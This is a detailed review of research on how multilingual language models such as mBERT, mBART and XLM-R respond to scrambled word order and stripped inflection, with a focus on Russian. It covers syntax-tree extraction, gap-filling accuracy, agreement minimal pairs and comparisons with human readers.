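Both methods recover rather poor trees. Using an algorithm that forbids crossing links, Wu and colleagues reached a UUAS of 52.1 percent in English, compared with 39.9 for a baseline that links each word to the next. The spanning-tree algorithm that Taktasheva and colleagues later chose did worse, reaching 33.2 percent on a stricter score that also counts the direction of links, slightly below the baseline's 35.0. Attention does no better. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) found heads that specialised in particular relations, but none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

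### How the trees changed

The measure of sensitivity is the change in UUAS:

change = UUAS(original) − UUAS(altered)

A positive value means that the altered sentence produced a worse tree. In one published example, an mBERT head scored 0.86 on the Swedish sentence *Treubiaceae är en familj av bladmossor* ("Treubiaceae is a family of ...") both before and after a phrase swap, a change of zero. The same head's score fell by 0.33 when the researchers shuffled the English sentence *Iyassu stoned me with gold*. If full stops count as tokens, these figures would fit six correct tokens out of seven in Swedish and a loss of two out of six in English. In sentences this short, a single wrong link changes the score considerably.

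Across the full data, both models were little or not at all sensitive to phrase swaps and clause rotation, but more sensitive to full shuffling. Russian had more insensitive attention heads than English or Swedish, particularly for clause rotation. mBART was more robust than mBERT. On most tasks in Swedish, mBART's change in UUAS was negative, meaning that the corrupted sentences produced better trees than the intact ones.

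The researchers attribute mBART's robustness to its training, which included restoring shuffled input. But this training shuffled whole sentences within a passage, so it did not teach the model to repair scrambled words within a sentence. The two models were also trained on different text in different sets of languages, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the training data from those of the training method.

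### Removing position information

The researchers also replaced the trained models' position encodings with random values or zeros. This had little effect on the change in UUAS for mBERT's attention heads in English. With the masking method, mBERT's impact tables for original and altered sentences differed noticeably from the usual pattern only when its encodings were zero, and mBART's hardly differed. The researchers conclude that the models barely use position to build syntax trees.

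That conclusion is too strong. A model of this kind with zeroed positional encodings cannot distinguish a sentence from its shuffled version, so the change in UUAS should be zero. If the change is also close to zero with the usual encodings, most heads were already producing trees that hardly depended on word order. Such trees are poor, so this result may reflect the extraction method more than the model.

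Another of their measurements shows that order does affect attention. They compared each word's attention weights in the original and shuffled sentences, and the difference was significantly smaller with random or zero encodings. So at least part of the models' response to shuffling normally comes from position information. (Removing the encodings from a trained model is also different from training one without them, which other researchers have tried.)

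The researchers also compared a word's hidden-state vectors before and after changing the sentence, with less clear results. Similarity fell towards the output layer after phrase swaps and clause rotation, but they describe it as high after full shuffling, which is the opposite of what the tree scores would suggest.

### Sentence probabilities

The last test used pseudo-perplexity, which relies on the same masked-token probabilities as minimal-pair tests. The main version averages over the n tokens in the sentence, so long sentences are not penalised just for their length:

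score = (1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | all other tokens)

In all three languages, the score fell as the corruption became more severe. Sentences with swapped phrases scored relatively high, while rotated and fully shuffled sentences scored significantly lower. Statistical tests confirmed that the score distributions for intact and altered sentences differed. The models are therefore sensitive to clause rotation, even though the extracted trees barely change.

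### Four readings of low sensitivity in Russian

There are at least four possible reasons why the trees change so little in Russian:

- The altered sentence is still acceptable Russian, so a good model should not react much.
- The model ignores word order.
- The method recovered the original tree so poorly that there was little to lose.
- The model reacts to the change, but UUAS does not register it.

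Both models gave altered Russian sentences lower probabilities, which is evidence that they do not ignore word order. This does not show that the models detect bad grammar, because an acceptable order that is rare in writing would also lower the probability.

Poor recovery of the original trees is a problem in all three languages. The table shows the lowest and highest UUAS the researchers report for mBERT. They don't specify whether these figures are for intact or altered sentences, but intact is more likely, because shuffled sentences are unlikely to produce the best trees.

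| Task | Method | English | Swedish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase swap | Attention | 0.32–0.33 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.36–0.38 |
| Phrase swap | Masking | 0.36–0.44 | 0.37–0.46 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Clause rotation | Attention | 0.20–0.21 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Clause rotation | Masking | 0.23–0.29 | 0.25–0.33 | 0.23–0.28 |
| Full shuffle | Attention | 0.37–0.38 | 0.38–0.41 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Full shuffle | Masking | 0.39–0.47 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.46–0.54 |

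For clause rotation, attention recovered only about a fifth of the links in every language. Scores therefore had little room to fall, but Russian had at least as much room as English. For the other two tasks, Russian scores were higher than English ones. In their discussion, the researchers refer to lower probing performance in Russian and connect it with flexible word order, but these figures do not support that.

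Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, extracted trees from mBERT's attention heads for translations of the same 1,000 sentences. Linking neighbouring words gave a UUAS of 36 percent in English, 39 in Swedish and 42 in Russian, and the best of the 144 heads reached 47, 51 and 51. A score of 0.20 is therefore probably lower than linking neighbours would give. The trained probe of Chi and colleagues did far better in every language they tested, so the hidden states contain much more syntax than these methods extract.

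Lowphansirikul, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) applied the masking method to 28 languages in *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping*. Average UUAS was 59.6 percent for languages in mBERT's training data and 55.8 percent for the rest. Most of what the method recovers therefore seems not to require much knowledge of the language, although the two groups have different test sentences and some languages outside the training data have close relatives in it.

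UUAS probably also misses changes the model registers. Rotation moves branches around the main verb but leaves the links inside each branch intact. If a 20-word sentence has three branches, only three of its 19 links connect a branch to the verb. Losing all three would lower UUAS by 0.16, and the method probably had not found most of them even before rotation.

Phrase swaps can raise the score even when the result is ungrammatical. In UD, the preposition *to* depends on *school*, and *school* depends on *go*. A rule that links only neighbouring words gets two of the six links right in *He did not go to school yesterday*, a score of 0.33. In *He did not go school to yesterday*, it gets three right because *go* and *school* are now adjacent, and the score rises to 0.50. This could explain some of mBART's negative values.

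Attention weights also reflect things other than syntax. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) gives as examples words that refer to the same thing and words with similar meanings, which may attract attention wherever they are in the sentence. A more sensitive test would track only subjects and objects. In English, the best BERT head that Htut and colleagues found identified 86 percent of verb-object links, compared with 41 percent for a rule based on the most common distance between the two words.

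The data make it unlikely that the models ignore word order. The weak trees and coarse measure can explain why sensitivity is low in general, but not why it is lowest in Russian. This could be because the corrupted sentences are more often acceptable in Russian. The contrast is clearest for clause rotation, which supports this explanation, but the published results can't confirm it.

### The filter on rotated sentences

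Şahin and Steedman (2019) introduced the rotation method in *Data Augmentation via Dependency Tree Morphing for Low-Resource Languages*. They designed it to produce extra training sentences, rather than corrupted ones, for languages with small treebanks, many of them Slavic, Baltic, Uralic or Turkic. They reasoned that case marking would preserve the meaning when subjects and objects moved. For example, they turned Turkish *Babası ona bir mektup yazdı* ("Her father wrote her a letter") into *Yazdı babası ona bir mektup*, with the verb first. They expected the same operation to produce mostly noise in English.

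Şahin and Steedman found that adding rotated sentences to the training data improved part-of-speech tagging in most of the Slavic languages they tried, by as much as 2.5 percentage points in Belarusian. They acknowledge that some of the rotated sentences were ungrammatical, but the "corrupted" Russian sentences still came from a procedure for making usable Slavic ones.

The Russian results therefore depend heavily on the filter. *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* used hand-written rules for each language to remove rotations that had not damaged the sentence. Such rules are hard to write for Russian, where whether a word order sounds right often depends on what the listener already knows. The paper reports neither how many sentences the rules removed nor any ratings by native speakers.

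Their own example shows the difficulty. *That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her* puts the object clause first, an order they list as possible in English. The Russian translation is arguably also acceptable in a suitable context, but the Swedish one is clearly wrong because the verb no longer comes second. If many Russian sentences like this passed the filter, we would expect a good model to show low sensitivity. If the filter was strict enough to remove them, the remaining Russian sentences are an unusual selection and may not be comparable with the English ones.

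Phrase swaps are safer, since putting a Russian preposition after its noun is plainly wrong, but some swaps still produce correct Russian. For example, reversing *dva chasa* ("two hours") gives *chasa dva*, which means "about two hours". Researchers could use ratings from speakers to recompute the results for unacceptable sentences only, which would be a much better test.

### Missing words and wrong endings

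Corrupting endings avoids some of these problems, because a wrong case or number is usually an error in any word order. For the perturbation tasks in *Morph Call*, Mikhailov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish intact sentences from corrupted ones, using the average of each sentence's token vectors. Depending on the task, they removed function words such as articles and prepositions, changed an ending, as in *It make a huge difference*, or put a Russian subject in the accusative.

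Other classifiers were trained without a language model, on counts of letter sequences or subword tokens. The table compares the best count-based score with the language models' scores, averaged over layers. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Corruption | Language | Best count | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words removed | English | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Function words removed | Russian | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
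| Articles removed | German | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subject number | English | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Subject number | French | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Subject number | Russian | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Subject case | Russian | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Verb number | English | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Verb number | German | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Verb number | Russian | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Verb gender | Russian | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
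| Verb person | Russian | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Detecting missing function words requires no knowledge of grammar. A long sentence with no articles or prepositions is suspicious whatever its structure, and counting function words detects these sentences as well as the models do. High scores on these tasks are therefore not evidence of syntactic knowledge.

Wrong endings are a better test, because most scores based on counts are close to chance and the models usually exceed them by around ten points or more. The main exception is Russian verb person. First- and second-person verbs are rare in much written text, so changing third-person verbs into them may make corrupted sentences recognisable from the ending alone. Count-based scores were also high for demonstratives with the wrong number, such as *diesen* for *dieser*, where the German score was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for mBERT.

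Here Russian looks easier than English, whereas the tree experiments suggested the opposite. The small English training sets, with 1,115 sentences for verb number against 7,160 in Russian, probably account for some of the gap. But French had only 1,219 training sentences for subject number and still reached 0.71. Another likely reason is that a wrong ending causes more conflicts in an inflected language. A Russian noun in the wrong number may disagree with its adjective as well as its verb, which gives the classifier more chances to detect the error. Higher scores in Russian may therefore reflect more redundant marking rather than better knowledge of agreement.

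### Local and global structure across languages

Multilingual studies of sensitivity to word order are still rare, as Feldman and colleagues noted in 2026. The broadest is *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), by Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues. They trained mBERT and XLM-R, which read subword tokens, and Canine, which reads characters, on English versions of standard tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on other languages, reordering the text's characters or subword tokens in 43 ways. For sentence retrieval, they used the models without training them on the task.

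The damage was measured locally, by the loss of neighbouring character pairs, and globally, by the average distance each character moved as a share of the text's length. Flipping neighbouring characters causes a lot of local damage but little global damage, and moving long stretches of text does the reverse.

Performance fell as local damage increased, while global damage predicted performance much less well. This was also true for Canine, so broken-up subword tokens cannot fully explain the pattern. The pattern was weaker for languages written in Chinese characters, probably because each character keeps its meaning when it moves, whereas shuffling the letters of *water* destroys the word.

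These findings seem to conflict with the tree experiments, in which models hardly reacted to local changes, because "local" refers to different things. Swapping *to* and *school* leaves both words intact and counts as minor damage here, while the changes that lower performance most destroy spelling. The original English study, *Local Structure Matters Most* (2021), connects local structure mainly with building words out of characters, and suggests that models can solve many of the tasks from the words without their order. In Russian or Finnish, scrambling characters also destroys the case endings, so a drop in performance could come from the loss of vocabulary, inflection or both.

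The claim that the pattern holds in over 120 languages also needs qualifying. Only one of the eight tasks covers 122 languages, and the others cover between 3 and 15. That one task is matching sentences with their translations, which requires little grammar. The exception to the pattern was PAWS-X, in which models judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. Moving words far from their original positions did hurt performance on this task. But PAWS-X covers only seven languages, which don't include Russian, Finnish or Turkish.

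A model may also be insensitive to corruption because it does not understand the language. *Detecting Languages Unintelligible to Multilingual Models through Local Structure Probes* (2022) found that in languages where damaging a sentence's local structure had little effect, models did hardly better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is unlikely to explain the Russian tree results, since mBERT and mBART were both trained on plenty of Russian, but it matters for inflected languages with little text online.

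Later work on generative models points to writing systems as a further complication. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* identified the internal units in Llama and Gemma models that respond mainly to one language, then repeated the search with shuffled sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the two sets often exceeded 0.7 (1 means identical) for languages in Cyrillic and other distinctive scripts. Among sparse features, the overlap was somewhat lower for several languages in the Latin alphabet. Shuffled Russian is still recognisable by its letters, so a high overlap does not show whether the model knows that Russian word order is flexible.

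## Predicting a hidden word after order or inflection is removed

Feldman, Barak and Peng damaged sentences and tested how well mBERT and XLM-R could fill gaps in them, the task both models were trained on. The results therefore do not depend on a probe or a method for extracting trees. They reasoned that a model that uses inflection should predict words in scrambled text better in a language like Russian, where the endings survive the scrambling. A model that relies mainly on word order would put such languages at a disadvantage.

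### Hiding one word and damaging the rest

The researchers took up to 400 sentences per language from UD treebanks of English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. In each sentence, they hid one content word by replacing every piece of it with a mask token, and then altered the sentence. The table is based on their example.

| Change | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | the scientist ___ the books yesterday | analyzed |
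| Full shuffle | yesterday the the scientist books ___ | analyzed |
| Content words shuffled | the books scientist the yesterday ___ | analyzed |
| Head swap | the scientist books the ___ yesterday | analyzed |
| Lemmas | the scientist ___ the book yesterday | analyze |

A head swap exchanges a word with one that depends on it in the syntax tree, here the verb with its object. Lemma replacement puts every word into its dictionary form. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole word. The researchers averaged three runs with different random choices, each using about 300 sentences per condition. The next table gives mBERT's accuracy in percent.

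| Language | Intact | Full shuffle | Content shuffle | Head swap | Lemmas | Content shuffle and lemmas | Full shuffle and lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 16.7 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| Chinese | 44.3 | 2.3 | 22.3 | 13.3 | 44.8 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| German | 14.3 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Spanish | 25.1 | 1.3 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| Russian | 27.6 | 0.8 | 11.9 | 6.3 | 11.9 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

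Scores are low even on intact sentences, because several words fit most gaps. XLM-R scored between 29.3 and 33.8 percent on these sentences. After full shuffling, neither model exceeded 2.5 percent in any language, and mBERT's 0.8 percent in Russian means about two correct predictions per run. Allowing five guesses hardly helped with shuffled sentences. The best score in any language was 6.7 percent, and mBERT's score in Russian fell from 40.3 percent on intact sentences to 1.4 percent on shuffled ones.

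### Sensitivity to each change

Because the starting scores differ so much, the researchers express each loss as a share of the accuracy A on intact sentences:

S = (A(intact) − A(altered)) / A(intact)

The table gives S in percent, with mBERT first and XLM-R second.

| Language | Full shuffle | Content shuffle | Head swap | Lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.5 / 98.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 72.5 / 73.9 | 23.8 / 27.9 |
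| Chinese | 94.9 / 92.3 | 49.7 / 53.8 | 70.1 / 66.2 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| German | 91.2 / 96.3 | 47.4 / 42.2 | 45.6 / 50.4 | 57.9 / 55.6 |
| Spanish | 95.0 / 96.3 | 43.0 / 48.1 | 75.0 / 70.4 | 43.0 / 46.7 |
| Russian | 97.2 / 95.7 | 56.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 73.3 | 56.9 / 56.9 |

Case endings in Russian did not visibly limit the drop in accuracy from full shuffling. Replacing words with their lemmas did not lower accuracy in Chinese, where it changed under 1 percent of the words, but it lowered accuracy by more than half in German and Russian.

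Head swaps hurt prediction much less in German than in English. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to German inflection and function words, but the German test was also milder, since the swaps moved only 34 percent of German words, compared with 46 percent in English and 57 percent in Russian. Prediction suffered about as much in Russian as in English even though more Russian words moved, which could mean that inflection reduces the damage slightly in Russian. The figures are too crude to establish this because they show only how many words moved, not which ones or how far.

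### Why the interaction figure is hard to use

The researchers also asked whether order and inflection give the model the same information. If they do, a model that has already lost one should suffer less from losing the other. They measured this with an interaction score:

I = A(both changes) − [A(order changed) + A(lemmas) − A(intact)]

The square brackets contain the accuracy one would expect if the two losses simply added up. A positive I means that the combined damage was smaller than that sum. For mBERT in Russian with full shuffling, the expected accuracy is

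0.008 + 0.119 − 0.276 = −0.149

and so I = 0.008 − (−0.149) = 0.157, the largest value for mBERT in any of the five languages. But accuracy cannot fall below zero. Even if the model had failed on every sentence after both changes, I would have been 0.149, so nearly all of the score comes from this floor. The two values of 0.008 also cancel out, which leaves 0.276 − 0.119, the cost of lemma replacement alone.

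Feldman and colleagues point out this problem and look for support in the content-word shuffles, where accuracy stays further from zero. On the full set of valid items, the value of I was 0.096 for Russian in both models. But the same problem affects this figure, because in mBERT the shuffle reduced accuracy by 53 percent and lemma replacement reduced it by 63 percent, which add up to more than 100 percent.

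In English and Spanish, the accuracy expected from adding the losses is above zero, and I is still positive. I would be positive even without overlapping information if each change independently spoiled a fixed share of the answers. In English, mBERT keeps 56 percent of its accuracy after the content shuffle and 76 percent after lemma replacement, so independent losses would leave about 43 percent after both, an accuracy of 9.4 percent. The measured accuracy is 9.0 percent, while adding the losses predicts 7.1 percent. Independent losses predict 8.1 percent for Spanish and 5.1 percent for Russian, and the measured accuracies are 8.5 and 6.1 percent. Because independent losses always produce a positive I, multiplying the shares would have been a better starting point than adding the losses.

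### What a wrong answer can mean

Lemma replacement changes the correct answer as well as the sentence. In *the scientist ___ the book yesterday*, the scoring counts the grammatical *analyzed* as wrong and the ungrammatical *analyze* as correct. The Russian *Masha lyubit Vanyu* would become *Masha lyubit' Vanya*, roughly "Masha to-love Vanya", which is unlike anything in ordinary text. The 57 percent loss in Russian therefore combines the effects of the missing case endings, the strange text and the changed answer. The study did not test replacing only the context while still asking for the inflected word, which would separate these effects.

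Exact matching also penalises long words. If a model gets each piece of a word right 60 percent of the time, and the pieces are independent, it gets a three-piece word right only 22 percent of the time. The researchers excluded words of more than six pieces, which left so few Turkish items (108 for mBERT and 152 for XLM-R) that they moved Turkish to an appendix. Both models scored near zero even on intact Turkish sentences and sometimes did slightly better on altered ones. Replacing words with their lemmas appears to reduce Turkish accuracy by 14 percent for mBERT and 69 percent for XLM-R, but these percentages mean little with so few correct answers, so the study has no usable result for the only agglutinative language it tested.

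Shuffling a sentence makes it ungrammatical as well as changing its word order. It breaks up phrases, as it did in the probing experiments, and moves the gap, so the model may have to supply a verb where no verb belongs. As with the low sensitivity in the tree experiments, the result has several possible explanations. None of the shuffling methods was limited to word orders that Russian allows, so the sharp drop in performance does not show that the models would fail on *Vanyu lyubit Masha*.

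An earlier English experiment, in *What BERT is not* (2019), avoided part of this problem. It hid a word in the second of two sentences and shuffled only the first, which left the words around the gap intact. BERT's accuracy still dropped notably, so it was using the word order of the first sentence, at least in English.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that word order is the dominant cue in all five languages. Comparing order with inflection requires changes of similar strength, but full shuffling moved 94 percent of Russian words, while lemma replacement altered 56 percent. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch. It is safer to conclude that neither model can predict a hidden word in shuffled text, and that Russian endings do not make up for the lost word order.

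### Why retrained probes lose so little

Acs and colleagues used the same two models and found that shuffling lowered their probes' accuracy by only 6 to 7 percent. The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things.

Acs and colleagues shuffled the context but left the target word visible and in place. For example, a Finnish noun kept its *-ssa* ending, and a Russian verb kept its past-tense ending. The gap-filling test hid the target, so the model could use only the shuffled context.

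The probes' task was also easier, because they chose between at most 18 values. Guessing could reach 41 percent accuracy, so shuffling could lower their score by at most about 55 percent of its original value. When the answer is an exact word from a vocabulary of many thousands, guessing is almost never right, so the score can fall by 97 percent. A context can also reveal a hidden noun's case without revealing the noun. Between *v* ("in") and *zhivyot* ("lives"), a Russian noun is probably in the prepositional case, but it could be *house*, *city* or *forest*.

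Finally, the probes were trained on shuffled sentences and could adapt to them, whereas the models in the gap-filling test had been trained only on ordinary text.

Neither study varied these differences one at a time. A direct test would be to hide a Russian noun, shuffle the sentence, and train a probe to predict the noun's case. High accuracy would show that case information remains after shuffling even when the model cannot use it to predict the word.

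Results from English also suggest that how much a model needs word order depends heavily on the task. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-based classifiers on many of the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Between 75 and 90 percent of the classifiers' correct answers stayed the same after the words were randomly shuffled. To judge whether a review is positive, for example, a classifier can often rely on a few words such as *excellent*.

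A model may fail on shuffled text even when the original order is recoverable. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, used GPT-2 to put scrambled English back in order. Their program starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in three to five places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps a new arrangement if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, and stops when it finds no further improvement. In one example it fully restored a 15-word sentence.

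Shuffling lowered performance on nearly all the GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent once the program had reordered the words. The models could not use the shuffled text directly, although it still contained most of the information needed for the tasks. A similar procedure might help mBERT with shuffled Russian, and any natural word order would be enough, even if it differed from the original.

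### When order contradicts word meaning

Average scores can hide a model's use of word order because word meaning usually gives the same answer. A reader who sees *chef*, *chopped* and *onion* in any order knows who did the chopping. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) examined the rarer sentences in which word meaning suggests the wrong answer.

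For each layer of English BERT and GPT-2, they trained a classifier on 864 transitive subjects and 864 objects. They trained another on the model's fixed word vectors, which contain no context, and used it to sort the test nouns. A noun was prototypical if this classifier predicted its role correctly, as with *chef* as a subject, and non-prototypical if it predicted the wrong role.

For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high from the lowest layer onwards. For non-prototypical nouns, the classifiers did badly in the lower layers and became accurate only in higher ones. The low initial accuracy is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose these nouns for being misleading without context. The rise is more informative, since it shows the model adding information that contradicts the word's usual role. Most nouns are prototypical, so an average over all nouns is high at every layer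 and hides this change.

This could have come from the other words in the sentence rather than their order. The researchers therefore swapped subjects and objects to make sentences like *The onion chopped the chef*, which contain the same words as the originals. In the higher layers, the classifiers labelled the nouns correctly in both versions. Only word order distinguishes the two versions, so BERT and GPT-2 must encode how word order affects grammatical role.

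In a final test, the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained new classifiers on the result. Accuracy stayed steady for prototypical nouns but was near chance for other nouns. This qualifies the good results of retrained probes, which can adapt to scrambled text and keep a high average by relying on typical roles while failing on sentences where grammar is needed. But English nouns have no case endings. In a Russian version of the test, the endings would survive the scrambling, so accuracy on non-prototypical nouns would show whether the model could use them.

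### Tests that depend on case

German allows a direct test, because a masculine article shows whether its noun is the subject or the object. Reinig and Markert (2023), in *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?*, wrote 16,971 sentences such as *Der Arzt warnt den Kunden* ("The doctor warns the client") and paired each with two others:

- *Den Kunden warnt der Arzt* has the object first and means the same, so it follows from the original.
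- *Der Kunde warnt den Arzt* means that the client warns the doctor, so it does not follow.

The researchers fine-tuned models on a machine-translated German dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. mBERT was right on 100 percent of the pairs where one sentence follows from the other and 0.02 percent of those where it does not, so it accepted virtually every pair. GBERT-large, a bigger model trained only on German, scored 88 and 27 percent.

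The models may be able to represent German case despite these scores. Both sentences repeat all the words of the original, and classifiers of this kind often treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The translated training data also did little to correct this, since objects came first in only 1.8 percent of its simple clauses, compared with about 14 percent in ordinary German main clauses. Adding examples of the construction improved the results, though many were needed.

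Turkish allows a cleaner test because its sentences can remain grammatical after reordering. In *TurBLiMP*, Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly models preferred a correct case ending to a wrong one in all six orders of subject, object and verb. EuroLLM, a multilingual generative model with 9 billion parameters, preferred the correct ending on average in every order. Its margin, a difference in log probability, fell from 5.24 in the usual subject-object-verb order to 2.42 in verb-subject-object order. For BERTurk, a masked model trained only on Turkish, the margin fell from 13.41 to 7.87. The gap between native speakers' ratings of correct and incorrect sentences of the same kinds shrank less, from 1.98 to 1.68 on a standardised scale.

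The margins and ratings are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared. But both models had a large margin for object-verb-subject order, the second most common in a Turkish treebank of written text, so their confidence seems to depend partly on how often an order occurs. They recognise case in unusual orders, despite the collapse in performance on fully shuffled text.

Tests of other generative models provide less evidence about inflection. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found that thematic roles influence the sentence representations of four large language models more weakly than they influence human judgments. Some attention heads nevertheless captured the roles robustly, regardless of syntax. Measuring a model's overall representation can therefore miss information that individual attention heads capture.

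*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences, using a score that rises when sentences with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. The score was 0.47 when both models were given intact sentences, 0.44 when one was given paraphrases, and 0.22 when one was given scrambled sentences, about the same as for lists of words. But scrambling made little difference in the first layer. This fits the earlier results from BERT and GPT-2, whose lower layers mostly reflected the words themselves.

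*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested recent models on restoring scrambled four-unit expressions, including Japanese and Korean ones. The models often failed. Each expression has a single accepted order, which makes scoring easy. But remembering a fixed expression is a different skill from working out the structure of a new sentence.

### How well people understand scrambled sentences

A model's failure on scrambled text is more informative if people can do the same task. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, showed English and Russian speakers a verb and two nouns from a real sentence, with the nouns in random order and without case endings, and asked which noun performed the action. Participants were right about 89 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Russian. They did worst when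 the subject was inanimate and the object animate.

The researchers also estimated how often Russian speakers could do without word order if they kept the endings. In a sample of 194 transitive clauses, including ones with pronouns, word forms alone identified the subject in 86.6 percent. If people guess the remaining 13.4 percent as well as they did in the experiment, the total is

0.866 + 0.134 × 0.867 ≈ 0.98

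So a Russian reader should almost never need word order to tell subject from object in a simple clause. The estimate by Mahowald and colleagues covers only the subject, verb and object, so it does not extend to fully shuffled long sentences, where a reader also has to work out which adjective belongs to which noun and which noun to which verb.

Brain recordings suggest that people also tolerate only some violations of word order. In research summarised in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, the neural response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words when shuffling moved related words so far apart that readers could no longer combine neighbouring words.

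People can also struggle with word orders that the grammar allows. *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure* (2019) collected ratings of German subordinate clauses with nominative, accusative and dative noun phrases in different orders, along with ungrammatical versions that repeated a case. A score of 1 means speakers always rated the grammatical sentence higher, and 0.5 means they could not tell the difference. Scores were almost 1 when the nominative came first, but only 0.65 for one order with the nominative last.

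A fair human baseline for mBERT would have people guess the same missing words in the same shuffled sentences, and Feldman and colleagues propose collecting one. Russian speakers might well identify the missing noun's case much more often than the noun itself, so it would be useful to ask them for both.

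## Agreement tests that cover a hundred languages

Guessing an exact hidden word is so hard that mBERT's accuracy on shuffled sentences fell almost to zero, which left little to compare between languages. Minimal pairs are an easier and more specific test, because the model only has to give a higher probability to one form of a word than to another, such as *walk* rather than *walks* after *the boys*. Treebanks mark the subject of each verb, so a program can generate agreement pairs in bulk, and one benchmark now includes such pairs for 101 languages.

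### Scoring a pair

The invented numbers below are natural log probabilities that a generative model might assign to each word, given the words before it.

| Sentence | The | boys | walk / walks | home | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boys walk home | −3.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −17.0 |
| The boys walks home | −3.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 | −3.5 | −21.5 |

The model gets this pair right because −17.0 is higher than −21.5. The margin of 4.5 means that it assigns the acceptable sentence about 90 times the probability of the unacceptable one (e^4.5 ≈ 90). Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so a correct pair with a margin of 0.01 counts just as much.

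These numbers come directly from the model's output. They do not depend on a probing classifier trained on labelled examples, so they cannot reflect what such a classifier learned by itself.

Scoring the whole sentence matters when the verb comes first, as in *lyubit Masha Vanyu*, because a wrong plural verb only creates an agreement error that can affect a generative model's probabilities once the model reaches *Masha*. The total score still depends partly on how common each verb form is at the start of a sentence.

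Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a comparison within a pair can be informative even though probability and grammaticality are different things. They assume that a writer first chooses a message m and then makes a grammatical error with some small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, their assumptions give roughly

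P(acceptable) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(unacceptable) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

The probability of the message cancels out, leaving a ratio of K/ε, unless the two sentences suggest different messages. For example, GPT-2 gave *The moon emerge* a higher probability than the correct *The moons emerge*, presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

Hu and colleagues treat K as a constant. But a Russian or Turkish verb has many more forms than an English one, so there are more ways to get it wrong. If errors are spread over more forms, each wrong form is less probable and each pair is easier. A high score in an inflected language could partly reflect the size of its paradigms.

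### Early tests in four and five languages

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) found, in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, that English agreement is harder for recurrent networks than Russian, Italian or Hebrew agreement. They trained separate LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia per language. The test sentences came from UD treebanks and had at least three words between the two agreeing words. To stop the models from relying on meaning, they also replaced the content words with random ones that had the same grammatical features, which turned *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* into *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*.

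The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how often the more frequent of the two forms was correct in the nonsense sentences.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | More frequent form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 42.5 |
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 54.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 54.0 |

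The models clearly learned more than how common each form is. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that English is hardest because its limited inflection and ambiguous words give a model less reason to track structure. However, the languages were tested on different constructions, two for English and 21 for Russian. None of the Russian constructions involved subject-verb agreement, because a noun before a Russian verb need not be its subject.

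Agreement between two joined verbs was the only construction that occurred in all four languages. On the original sentences, the score was lowest for English, at 67.5 percent compared with 95.2 for Russian, partly because of ambiguous cases like *if you have any questions or need*, where *needs* could be a noun. On the nonsense versions, the English score was 82.5 percent, above Italian (78.5) and not far below Russian (86.7), so the results are fairly weak evidence that inflection helps.

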